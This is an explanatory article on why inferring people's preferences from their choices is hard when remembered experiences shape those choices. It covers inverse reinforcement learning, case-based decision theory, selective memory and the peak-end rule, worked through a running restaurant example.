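# Inferring Preferences from Behaviour When Memories Shape Choices

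## Why remembered experience complicates inferring what people want

Inferring preferences from behaviour means working out what people want from what they do. Economists do it to predict how people will respond to a new tax, and recommendation systems do it to pick the next film. One difficulty is that people's choices depend partly on their memories, which nobody else can see.

Suppose a woman lives near two restaurants, one Italian and one Thai, and books the Italian one nearly every Friday. She may prefer Italian food, or she may prefer Thai food but have once had a bad evening at the Thai restaurant, with a cold curry and an hour's wait. If she remembers that evening whenever she thinks of booking there, she may choose the Italian restaurant instead. Her bookings would look the same either way, so an observer, meaning any system that watches a person's choices and tries to infer what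 the person wants, could easily mistake the effect of one bad evening for a preference for Italian food.

### From choices to preferences

Much of this work grew out of an idea in economics called revealed preference, which holds that people's choices reveal what they prefer. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a simple example on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). If someone is offered a ham and cheese pizza or a bubblegum and pineapple one and takes the ham and cheese, we can infer that they prefer it. This seems fine for pizzas. But if we apply the idea strictly to the woman, we conclude too quickly that she prefers Italian because she books it, and we have no reason to inquire further.

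Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping AI systems under human control, gives a counterexample to reading preferences directly from choices. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. Anyone who inferred his preferences from his moves alone would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. Russell instead defines preferences over whole future lives. A person prefers one future to another if they would judge it better after experiencing both in compressed form, like two films. Everyday choices between partly described options are only evidence of that preference. On this view, there is no contradiction in the woman preferring Thai food and booking Italian every week.

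A reward function, which economists call a utility function, represents a person's preferences by giving each outcome a number for how much they value it. If a Thai dinner gets a higher number than an Italian one, the person prefers Thai. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this leaves too much out, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values that may share no common scale. This objection is more serious for choices about careers and marriages than for choices about dinner.

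In AI, inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward function that best explains observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Russell raised the idea of the inverse problem in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng defined it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, that econometricians had meanwhile developed very similar methods under the name of dynamic discrete choice.

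"Optimal" is a strong word for human behaviour, and most later work softens it with the Boltzmann choice rule. The rule makes better options likelier without making them certain:

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, V(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, V(c'))}$$

$V(c)$ is the value the person expects from option $c$, the sum runs over all the options, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At $\beta = 0$, every option is equally likely to be chosen. If one of two options is worth one unit more than the other, the person picks it about 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$. This probability approaches 100% as $\beta$ grows without limit.

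Memory affects the woman's choices through $V$. She decides whether to book based on her estimate, on the night, of how good the dinner will be, but the observer wants to infer how much she would value the dinner if she ate it. The Boltzmann rule allows for a gap between what people want and what they do, but only a random one, which varies in direction from one Friday to the next. Her memory of the bad evening lowers her estimate every week. An observer who allows only for random error will therefore interpret steady avoidance as steady dislike.

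Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied this kind of mistake, though they focused on false beliefs and temptation rather than memory. They mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking very well and still fail to identify what the smoker values. In one of their examples, an agent eats at a doughnut shop in two episodes out of three and at a vegetarian café in the third. A model that ignores temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model, which allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, which is not much better than even odds but contradicts what the raw count of visits suggests.

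They reached that figure with Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\, P(h)$$

The probability of a hypothesis $h$ after seeing data $d$, called the posterior, is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of $d$ if $h$ is true. Suppose one hypothesis is that the woman prefers Italian food, and the other is that she prefers Thai food but remembers a bad evening. If both predict Italian bookings equally strongly, each booking multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the odds between them remain the same as before, even after fifty more Fridays of Italian bookings.

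Still, an observer that considers both hypotheses would at least remain uncertain, while one that never considered memory would become increasingly confident that she loves pasta. This is the argument for joint inference, which means computing a probability distribution over preferences and memories together instead of fixing one and solving for the other.

### What happened, and what she remembers

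"Her past" could mean either her history or her memory state. Her history is everything that happened to her before the choice, whether she remembers it or not. Her memory state is what she retains or recalls of that history when she chooses. Her history might include six good dinners at the Thai place and one bad one, while her memory state on a given Friday includes only the bad one. An observer with years of booking records and restaurant reviews could know her history in some detail without knowing her memory state, and her booking depends on her memory state.

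*Inverse Online Learning* (2022) builds this distinction into a model of decision-makers who learn as they go. The model treats memory as an efficient summary of the history, one that the observer cannot see and has to reconstruct from behaviour. It also drops the common assumption that people revise their beliefs by perfect Bayesian inference, partly because people take shortcuts with long histories. The assumption matters for the woman because a perfect reasoner would weigh six good dinners against one bad one and probably go back.

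The past can enter her choice in four ways:

1. It can be evidence about the options, as when the cold curry leads her to expect another poor meal.
2. It can change her tastes or habits, so that after years of Fridays at the Italian place she really has come to like pasta better.
3. It can reach her only in part, because she has forgotten the good Thai dinners or because the bad one comes to mind first.
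4. It can be something she values in itself, as when she got engaged at the Italian restaurant and likes to sit where it happened.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell distinguishes preference updates from preference changes. In a preference update, a person who was unsure of her own preferences learns more about them through experience. His example is the durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to sewage. He had deliberately not tried it, so he did not know whether he would like it. In a preference change, the preference itself becomes different for some reason other than new evidence about what it was. In *If We Succeed*, a 2022 essay on the future of AI, Russell adds that changes of this kind are hard to explain as rational, since they make a person's future self less likely to satisfy her present preferences.

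All four explanations can fit the same bookings, but they call for different help. If the woman is acting on evidence, it would help to tell her that the Thai place has a new chef. If her tastes have changed, that news would help her little. If she has forgotten the good dinners, a reminder might help. If she goes because of the engagement, a better Italian restaurant across the street would be no improvement.

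### "Memory-laden preferences"

In AI research, the problem got its name from a phrase on one of Russell's slides. *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) lists his talk for 5 January 2019, at a conference in Puerto Rico. The talk proposed that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. How well this works depends a good deal on how people's preferences produce their behaviour. Russell's slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, list complications under the heading "Real(ish) humans". People are computationally limited, their emotions affect what they do, and their preferences adapt. They also have "inconsistent, non-additive, memory-laden preferences".

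He left the phrase undefined there, except to point to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's idea that each person has "two selves", one that lives through experiences and one that remembers them. "Non-additive" means that the value of an evening need not be the sum of the values of its minutes. "Memory-laden" covers more than one thing, and *Human Compatible*, published later the same year, briefly discusses three of them under the heading "Experience and memory". People choose new experiences by remembering old ones. Their memories may be faulty and incomplete. The memory of one delightful day can also sustain a person through years of drudgery, which makes it part of what the day was worth. The fourth role of memory, preference change, comes up in the pages that follow.

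The book describes the difficulty but offers no method for handling it. *The Future of AI*, a later Berkeley lecture by Russell, still listed "non-additive, memory-laden, retrospective/prospective preferences" as ongoing research.

Anyone designing a method to infer preferences from such behaviour faces three questions. The first is what the observer must assume about how people form and use memories. The second is which facts about preferences and memories are identifiable under those assumptions, meaning that unlimited data of the given kind would determine them. The third is whether the calculation is tractable, meaning that a computer could finish it in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

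On the first, Russell suggests in the podcast interview that an observer can rely on a weak assumption he calls minimal rationality, which is that people generally make the right choice when it is obvious. Someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal does not secretly want the coal. This is a sensible reply to sceptics who say that behaviour can never reveal preferences, but it helps little with memory. The woman's choice is also obvious to her, but because it seems obvious on the basis of one bad evening, she may still book the dinner she would enjoy less.

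The other two questions are hard even for an observer who ignores memory. Rawat and Rust count both among the field's basic challenges: many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and the amount of computation grows as the description of a situation includes more features. If each feature can take ten values, three features give a thousand possible situations and six give a million. Including a memory state adds more features, which the observer cannot see directly.

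### When a wrong answer does damage

None of this matters for some purposes. If the observer only has to predict next Friday's booking, "Italian" is a good guess whichever story is true. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) makes the same point about systems that infer preferences to copy an expert's behaviour, where wrong preferences are acceptable as long as the copying improves. When the aim is to learn the true preferences, accuracy is central, but no realistic model of human choice will be entirely free of error.

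Predicting the woman's choices accurately doesn't guarantee that a model has inferred her preferences correctly, either. Steinhardt and Evans point out that machine learning is good at being accurate about what it observes, but offers much less help in checking whether it has correctly inferred what it cannot observe. Her tastes and memories are both unobserved.

But the main reason to infer a reward function is to use it in new situations. Ng and Russell called a reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data could not show what a lower one would do, so economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict what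 owners would do under others. Google Maps has applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips, fitting a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24%.

A mistaken inference about preferences can also carry over to new settings. Suppose the woman moves to a city with forty restaurants and asks an AI assistant to book her birthday dinner. If the assistant has inferred that she loves Italian food, it will book the best Italian restaurant in town. But if she only disliked one Thai restaurant, now hundreds of miles away, the best choice was probably Thai. Nobody could have detected this error from the assistant's predictions in her old neighbourhood, because they were correct.

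In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) expect such problems to become more pressing as AI assistants grow more personal and have to infer preferences in tasks where people are still finding out what they like. Their example is a film viewer who tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. Early on, the viewing record is a poor guide to the viewer's taste, but it improves as the viewer keeps sampling. The woman doesn't keep sampling, so an assistant that books only Italian tables for her will never observe the Thai dinner that might have corrected its estimate of her preferences.

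## Remembered experiences as evidence about the options

The woman estimates how good a dinner will be mostly from her past dinners. To infer her preferences from her bookings, an observer needs a forward model, which predicts choices from given preferences and a given memory state. Psychologists and economists have built several forward models of people who treat their memories as evidence. In all of them, past experiences determine the estimate $V$ that enters the Boltzmann rule, but the models differ in how much weight they give each experience.

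### A running average

In the simplest model, she carries one number in her head for each restaurant. After every visit, she moves it part of the way towards what she has just experienced:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

$Q$ is her estimate of the restaurant and $r$ is how good the dinner turned out to be. The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far her estimate moves toward $r$. Psychologists call this update the delta rule. If the dinner was exactly as good as she expected, $r - Q$ is zero and her estimate doesn't change.

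Suppose friends take her to the Thai restaurant three times. She expects a 5 out of 10 before the first dinner, her learning rate is 0.5, and the dinners turn out to be worth 8, 8 and 2.

| Dinner | Worth ($r$) | Estimate before | Surprise ($r - Q$) | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | +3 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.5 | +1.5 | 7.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 7.25 | −5.25 | 4.625 |

Her estimate for the Thai place ends at 4.625, although the three dinners average 6. If she expects a dependable 6 at the Italian restaurant, she'll prefer to book there. Had the bad evening come first, her estimate would have ended at 6.875 and she would have preferred the Thai place, with the same taste in food.

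The order matters because old dinners fade. Applying the rule $n$ times gives

$$Q_n = (1-\alpha)^n Q_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-i}\, r_i$$

where $Q_0$ is her first guess. The latest dinner has weight $\alpha$, the one before it $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and so on, each weight smaller than the next by the same factor. In the example the weights are 0.5 for the bad dinner, 0.25 and 0.125 for the good ones, and 0.125 for her first guess.

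How quickly remembered experiences fade depends on the learning rate. After six good Thai dinners followed by a bad one, her estimate ends just below 5 and she stays away if $\alpha = 0.5$, but it ends at about 6.2 and she goes back if $\alpha = 0.2$. An observer who knew every dinner she had eaten, and how much she enjoyed each one, would still need to know her learning rate to predict whether she would go back.

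Her estimate also changes only when she visits. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 3$, and with estimates of 4.625 for Thai and 6 for the alternative, she chooses the Thai restaurant about one Friday in 63. One more dinner worth 8 would raise her estimate to 6.3 and make Thai her first choice, but on average she'd wait more than a year for it. Some versions of the model add forgetting, so estimates of neglected options drift back towards the first guess. Forgetting wouldn't make Thai her first choice, since her first guess was only 5.

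### Adding up similar cases

Someone who keeps only a running average has lost the individual dinners. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed a rule for people who still have them. A case consists of a problem the person faced, the act she chose and the result. To judge an act now, she adds up the utilities of past results, giving more weight to cases that resemble the present one. In the general form of the theory,

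$$U(a) = \sum_{(q,b,r)\in M} s\big((p,a),(q,b)\big)\,u(r)$$

where $p$ is the present problem, $a$ the act she is considering, and $M$ the set of cases she remembers. Each case has a problem $q$, an act $b$ and a result $r$. The function $s$ measures similarity and $u$ is her utility function. Since $s$ can compare different acts, a dreadful Vietnamese dinner could count a little against the Thai restaurant.

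Suppose a dinner worth 6 has utility zero for her. The six good Thai dinners then have utility +2 each and the bad one −4. If all seven count fully, the Thai restaurant scores 8 and the Italian one, where every dinner is worth 6, scores 0. Now suppose the bad dinner was in December with her parents, and it's December again and her parents are visiting. If the bad dinner has weight 1 and the good ones 0.2 each, the Thai score is 2.4 − 4 = −1.6, and she books Italian. In January she may well go back to Thai food, even if her tastes and memories haven't changed.

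Unlike the running average, this rule adds up her experiences, so the neutral point matters. Suppose it is 5 rather than 6, all past dinners count fully, and she has eaten fifty Italian dinners. The Thai restaurant now scores 15 and the Italian one 50, because every tolerable dinner there adds a point. She'll keep going to the Italian restaurant without looking for anything better. Gilboa and Schmeidler link this to satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough, with the neutral point as her aspiration level. Adding the same constant to every utility never changes a choice in ordinary expected-utility theory, but it can here, so an observer has to work out where her neutral point lies.

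Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002), in *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory*, worked out what choices could reveal about both $u$ and $s$. They proved that anyone whose preferences under different memories meet certain conditions, or axioms, chooses as if by the formula. One axiom is that if two separate sets of memories each favour the Thai restaurant, the two sets together must also favour it. Another is that enough repetitions of any favourable set must outweigh any unfavourable one. The second axiom is easy to doubt. They give the example of a voter who will not forgive a candidate's embezzlement however many good deeds follow, and many people feel the same way about a restaurant that gave them food poisoning.

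Utility and similarity enter the formula only as a product, so a bad dinner might count heavily either because it was awful or because it closely resembles tonight's. The two can still be separated by comparing changes within one case. Suppose the woman is exactly undecided, and improving her first Thai dinner from poor to fair would just offset some worsening of her second. If improving the first from good to excellent would offset the same worsening, then the two improvements are worth the same to her. The similarity weight cancels because both improvements happen to the same dinner.

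With enough comparisons of this kind, an observer can determine her utilities except for the choice of unit. Similarity is less fully determined, because her choices depend only on how much more a past evening resembles one option than the other. Adding the same constant to its similarity with both would leave her choices unchanged. And in one of the two versions of the theory that Gilboa and colleagues analyse, the observer can reverse the sign of every utility and every similarity and fit the choices just as well. The woman would then love cold curry, but treat having had it at the Thai restaurant as a reason to book Italian. The other version excludes this by taking her ranking of the outcomes as given.

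But all this requires choices under memories she doesn't have. Each real booking adds a case to her memory, so the observer never sees her choose twice from the same memory, let alone from the same memory with one dinner altered. Gilboa and colleagues say that one actual sequence of choices will usually be too little to determine similarity, and certainly too little to determine both similarity and utility.

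Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues (2017), in *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable*, avoided this problem by giving participants the cases. They showed 53 students in Rotterdam how property prices had risen in some places, then asked them to choose between a gamble on house prices in one Dutch province and a gamble on apartment prices in another. They adjusted one of the growth figures until the student was indifferent between the gambles. For one student, this happened when the figure for houses in Limburg reached 19.8%. If one figure has to move 10 points to produce indifference and another has to move 20, the first has twice the weight. This ratio doesn't depend on what the students already knew about Dutch property.

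The students behaved as the theory predicts in every test except one, in which the weight of a case depended on which other cases were present. This supports the formula fairly well, though for figures on a screen rather than events people had lived through, and Bleichrodt and colleagues assumed that utility was linear in money instead of measuring it. Because nobody can forget on request, they told the students that some of the figures were true and others invented, without saying which. The students could then make each choice as if its own figures were the real ones, which would not be possible with the woman's dinners.

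### What comes to mind

In the examples so far, every past dinner had some influence on her choice. In practice, only some of them come to mind. Economists have modelled this in two main ways, one about what triggers a memory and the other about which memories are easiest to recall.

*Memory, Attention, and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2020) models how an option reminds a person of similar experiences. These form a norm, the price and quality that seem normal to her, and she focuses on whatever departs from it. A £14 curry looks expensive to someone who remembers paying £9 in her last town, and ordinary to someone who has just moved from a town where curry costs more. They could like curry equally and have the same income, yet only the first walks out. An observer who ignored their memories would conclude that they value curry differently.

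Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Selective-Memory Equilibrium*, study what happens in the long run when some experiences are easier to recall than others. In their model, a memory function gives the probability that a person recalls an experience, depending on what happened and on the present situation. Each time she chooses, she recalls a random selection of her past experiences and reasons correctly from them, except that she treats them as the only ones she had.

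Suppose a share $p$ of Thai dinners is good, and a good dinner is $k$ times as likely to come to mind as a bad one. After many dinners, she'll believe that the share of good ones is

$$\hat p = \frac{k\,p}{k\,p + (1-p)}$$

If six dinners in seven are good and $k = 0.2$, the true share of good dinners is 86%, but she believes it is about 55%. With good dinners worth 8 and bad ones worth 2, she expects 5.3 from the Thai restaurant, although the true average is 7.1, so she prefers a dependable 6 at the Italian one. More experience doesn't correct her estimate, because she accumulates good and bad memories in the same distorted proportion. Even if her office takes everyone to the Thai restaurant each month for years, she'll go on booking Italian for herself.

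Fudenberg and colleagues call such a lasting pattern a selective-memory equilibrium, in which a person's choices are the best available given the beliefs her distorted memories support. They prove that if her behaviour settles down at all, it settles into such an equilibrium. In their example, someone passes half of a series of tests, remembers every pass, and remembers each failure with probability 0.8. He comes to believe he passes five times in nine.

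A bias in memory can cause permanent error if a person's recall of a dinner depends on how the evening went. If recall depends only on the occasion, so that December dinners come to mind in December, she is as likely to recall good evenings as bad ones, and her long-run choices are ones that a person with perfect memory could reach. This assumes she allows for the possibility that December dinners differ from others.

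Forgetting can also lead her back to Thai food. If she has had only a few Thai dinners, on some Fridays she will remember none of them and rely on her first guess. If that guess was high enough, she goes, and Fudenberg and colleagues show that her avoidance then can't be permanent. A first guess of only 5 is too low for this to happen.

Most of the evidence they cite is about people remembering what flatters or pleases them. In Zimmermann's (2020) experiment, people given bad news about their performance on an IQ test were about 20% more likely to say a month later that they couldn't recall it, even though saying so cost them money. In *Hippocampal-cingulate dynamics in the human brain link reinforcement-learning and memory* (Qasim, Panov and colleagues, 2026), neurosurgical patients gambled for money and saw a different image with each result. A reward that exceeded expectations made the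 patients more likely to recognise its image afterwards. On this evidence, we might expect the woman to remember the good Thai dinners.

But people also remember extreme experiences better than ordinary ones. Her average Thai dinner is worth about 7.1, so the bad one is five points from the average and the good ones are less than one point from it. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a bias towards extremes can make a moderately cautious person behave like a very cautious one. An investor who remembers one crash better than hundreds of dull days will avoid shares, and an economist who looks only at the investments will infer an intense dislike of risk, which is the same mistake as in the Italian food example.

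Selective memory is hard to correct for because, apart from some borderline cases, every stable pattern of choice it produces could also come from a person who remembers everything but is stubbornly wrong about how the world works. Reminding the woman of her good dinners might change her mind in the first case but would do nothing in the second. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest asking people both what they remember and what they believe.

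### Preferences assembled at the moment of choice

So far we have assumed that the woman has a fixed utility for each kind of dinner and that memory affects only her forecast. Many psychologists think this is too simple. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences From Memory* (2006), argue that preferences are products of memory. On their account, a gourmand becomes a gourmet as experience of food becomes more finely organised in memory. They criticise economists and decision researchers for treating choice as a mathematical transformation of the options' features while leaving out how people retrieve what they know about the options.

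On a mild reading of this claim, the woman assembles her estimate when she needs it, but there is still a fact about how much she would enjoy the curry. An observer could try to infer that fact, and every model above would remain usable. On a strong reading, there is no such fact until she starts thinking about it. The review *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices* reports that choices depend heavily on which other options are available, and presents this as contradicting the idea that people simply retrieve stable preferences. The finding does contradict that idea, but it is weaker evidence for the strong reading, since a person can make a poor estimate of something definite.

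An easier question is when people do the assembling. Suppose the woman knows that a lunch stall gets its food from the Thai restaurant's kitchen, and she has a wonderful lunch there. She could think better of the restaurant right away, or she could make the connection only on Friday, when she decides where to book.

Nicholas, Daw and Shohamy (2025), in *Proactive and reactive construction of memory-based preferences*, tested this with 39 people in a brain scanner. The participants first learned pairs of images in which the first image led to the second. Then they learned that some of the second images earned a dollar and others earned nothing. Finally they chose between first images, which had never earned anything directly, so to choose well they had to combine what they had learned about the pairs with what they had learned about the rewards.

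The images were faces, scenes and objects, which produce different patterns of brain activity. Nicholas and colleagues trained a classifier on these patterns and used it to detect when someone looking at a face, for example, was also recalling the scene linked to it. They also varied how the images were linked. In the "Fan Out" condition, one first image could lead to either of two second images. In the "Fan In" condition, two first images led to the same second image, so two memories competed for recall when that second image earned a dollar.

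People chose well in both conditions, and their faster choices tended to be more accurate. This suggests that they had already worked out the link when they saw the dollar, since working it out during the choice would have taken time. The scans also support this. In the Fan Out condition, where Nicholas and colleagues could compare the two moments, people who recalled the linked image more during reward learning than at choice chose more accurately. They may also have chosen faster, though that result was marginal. Recall of the linked image at choice was more common in the Fan In condition, which suggests that people put off the linking when competition made it harder to do early.

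The evidence for that last step is incomplete, because Nicholas and colleagues' design didn't let them measure early recall in the Fan In condition. They also accept that recall may have strengthened the links between images instead of passing value along them. Still, people apparently make such connections both before a choice and during it, and the difference matters to an observer. If the woman made the connection over lunch, her opinion of the restaurant has already risen, and forgetting where the stall gets its food won't affect Friday's booking. If she didn't, her lunch will affect the booking only if she remembers the connection on Friday.

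Choosing may even change what she remembers next time. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* describes a proposal that retrieving an item's value during a decision opens that value to revision. If so, her view of the restaurants might have shifted with each of her fifty bookings, even if every dinner was the same.

### How much of the past people's choices carry

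These models differ in how much of a person's history influences her choices. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, measured this with an unusually large dataset of 617,871 choices by 862 people. In their game, people repeatedly chose among four images, each of which paid between 1 and 100 points. The payoffs drifted over time, so people had to keep learning.

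Eckstein and colleagues first compared 48 variants of the delta rule to find the best one, with additions such as forgetting and a tendency to repeat the last choice. The best variant correctly predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, compared with 25% for guessing. An unconstrained neural network that could use the whole sequence of choices and rewards predicted 68.3%, so people's choices contained some pattern that a running average did not capture.

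To find out what it was, Eckstein and colleagues replaced parts of the model with small neural networks, one part at a time. Replacing the delta rule with a network that could learn any formula for combining the old estimate with the new reward raised accuracy only to 60.8%, which was not a significant improvement, and the formula it learned was close to the delta rule. Letting the update also depend on the estimates for the other three images raised accuracy to 65.4%. Accuracy reached the full 68.3% only when they gave the model a separate memory, which recorded many features of past rewards and choices and affected how the model valued each new reward.

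A running average does not capture trends. Suppose a diner rated her last meal at each of two restaurants an 8, but rated the meal before that a 4 at one and a 9 at the other. A running average favours the restaurant with the 9, but people in the game tended to return to the option that had improved, as if they expected it to keep improving. An observer who assumed she used a running average would attribute her enthusiasm for the improving restaurant to taste.

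Eckstein and colleagues found that parts of the fitted memory tracked the last few rewards and others tracked the whole history. A run of unusually high or low rewards could change the response to an identical later reward for several dozen turns. Because they fitted a single model to everybody, a richer memory might have improved predictions partly by picking up what kind of person was playing. They ran further analyses and concluded that this didn't explain the main results, though it may have contributed.

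It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond this game. *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* applied similar models to humans and other primates in tasks where the better option suddenly becomes the worse one. The most accurate variant used extra information about context. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, replaces the running average with short-term memory and habit. A game that lasts minutes also can't show what people carry over from dinners months apart. But if a single number per option is too little to describe how people choose among four images, it is unlikely to be enough for restaurants.

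### What the observer would have to infer

Each model gives the observer a different set of unknowns, on top of the woman's utilities.

| Model | Lasting facts about her | What may differ from one Friday to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Running average | Learning rate and first guesses | One estimate per restaurant |
| Case-based | Neutral point and similarity weights | The cases in memory and how closely each resembles tonight |
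| Selective recall | How likely she is to recall each kind of evening in each kind of situation | The evenings that come to mind |
| Linking memories | When she tends to make connections | The connections she has made so far |
| Rich memory | How past rewards and choices affect her response to new ones | Several summaries of her whole history |

The running average leaves the observer the least to infer. An observer who knows the diner's history, utilities, learning rate and first guesses can calculate her estimates, and so knows her whole memory state. Under selective recall, the observer could know all the lasting facts about her and still not know which past dinners she is recalling tonight, since seven past dinners give 128 possible sets.

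The observer also can't always work out the woman's memory first and her preferences afterwards. If people remember extreme evenings best, the chance that she recalls a dinner depends on how much she liked or hated it, which is part of what the observer is trying to find out. Psychologists can avoid this problem in the laboratory. Eckstein and colleagues knew how many points each choice had earned because the number appeared on the screen. But only the woman knows how good the curry was, and by Friday she may not remember it accurately.

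## When people value the memories themselves

People use memories to make predictions, but they also enjoy some memories and suffer from others. So far the woman has used hers only to predict her next dinner, so an observer could treat any distortion in them as an error to correct. But if she pays for a grand dinner partly so that she can look back on it, the memory is part of what she wants, and an observer who corrected for it would ignore part of her preferences.

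### What people keep of an experience

Kahneman's distinction between two selves rests on two ways of scoring an experience. Moment utility is how good or bad it feels at each instant, and remembered utility is how good or bad it seems in retrospect. The obvious way to score the whole experience is to add up its moment utilities. Any such sum satisfies what Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call temporal monotonicity, which means that extra moments of misery make an experience worse overall and extra moments of pleasure make it better. They think this has the force of a logical principle, but remembered utility doesn't follow it.

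Remembered utility is often close to the average of how people felt at the most intense moment and at the last one, which psychologists call the peak-end rule. Suppose someone rates her discomfort every five minutes and gives 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. The peak and the end are both 8, so the average is 8. If the episode continues for five more minutes at 4, the average falls to 6, although the ratings now add up to 19 instead of 15. Varey and Kahneman showed people these ratings as if they were someone else's, and people judged the longer episode much less unpleasant. The rule implies duration neglect, since the length of an episode doesn't enter the average.

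Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether this would lead people to choose more pain. Thirty-two male students put one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, which hurts. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurts, but less. Half the students had the long trial first. The experimenter then told all the students that there would be a third trial and let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

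Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the long trial. On a discomfort scale from 0 to 14, the average reading was about 8.3 after 60 seconds and fell by 2.65 over the last 30 seconds. Of the 21 students who felt a clear improvement, 17 chose the long trial, while the 11 who felt little or none split almost evenly, as the peak-end rule predicts. Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without the discomfort meter, in case it had drawn attention to the final moments, and 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

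Six of the students thought the long trial was shorter, and nine noticed no difference. The rest remembered that it had lasted longer but mostly didn't use that fact when choosing. One of them muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

Ten years later, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) reported a test with 682 hospital outpatients in *Memories of colonoscopy*. A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, and these patients were awake for it. For a random half of them, the doctor left the tip of the tube in the rectum for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what came before. Patients ranked the procedure among eight unpleasant experiences, with 8 as the worst. The average rank was 4.1 among those who had the longer version and 4.6 among the others.

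Over a median follow-up of 5.3 years, about half of the patients came back for another colonoscopy. The odds of returning were 1.41 times as high after the longer version, which is roughly the difference between return rates of 46% and 55%. That result was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.038), so the trial provides stronger evidence about patients' memories than about their later behaviour.

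The peak-end rule has exceptions. Kahneman and colleagues thought duration would matter when an episode was much longer or shorter than people expected, and suspected that first moments sometimes dominate. They also thought people might forget the hope they felt during an episode that ended in disappointment. Ariely (1998), in *Combining Experiences Over Time*, pointed to how quickly the pain rises or falls. An observer could use the rule as a first approximation for short episodes of pain, but it would be risky to apply it to something as long as a marriage.

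None of this shows that anyone wanted a better memory. Kahneman and colleagues think the students made a mistake. Most of them said, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, and nobody mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that anyone would have refused a dry towel if the experimenter had offered one after 60 seconds. On this reading, the students used their memories as evidence of which trial was less unpleasant, as the woman does when she avoids the Thai restaurant, but their memories misled them. However, someone who knowingly accepted another half-minute of pain to get a milder memory would make the same choice.

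### Adding memories to the utility function

Minardi and Savochkin (2023), in *Time for Memorable Consumption*, provide a model of that second kind of person. She judges a stream of experiences $f = (f_0, f_1, \ldots, f_{T-1})$, one for each period, by

$$V(f) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta^t \left[\,u(f_t) + M(f_{t-1}, \ldots, f_0)\,\right]$$

Here $u(f_t)$ is how much she enjoys period $t$'s experience at the time, and $M$ is how much she enjoys remembering, during period $t$, everything that came before. $M$ is negative for memories she would rather not have. The discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, makes later periods count for less. It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the Boltzmann rule. If $M$ is always zero, the formula reduces to the standard economic model of choice over time.

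In a simpler special case, she carries a single stock of memories from one period to the next:

$$m_t = \psi(m_{t-1}, f_t)$$

The stock starts at zero, and each new experience changes it according to the rule $\psi$. In period $t$, she enjoys the stock $m_{t-1}$ carried over from the previous period.

Suppose the woman is choosing between a curry and a dinner-dance on a river boat. The curry is worth 8 to her on the night and leaves no lasting memory. The boat is worth only 6 on the night because the food is worse, but it adds 4 to her stock of memories, which halves every week. Let $\beta$ be 0.9, and suppose she stays at home on the next three Fridays, which is worth 0.

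| Friday | Enjoyment at the time | Enjoyment of memories | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.729 | 0.73 |

The boat is worth 11.95 in total and the curry 8, so she takes the boat. An observer who left out memory would conclude that she likes boat dinners better than curry, even though she'd enjoy the curry more on the night.

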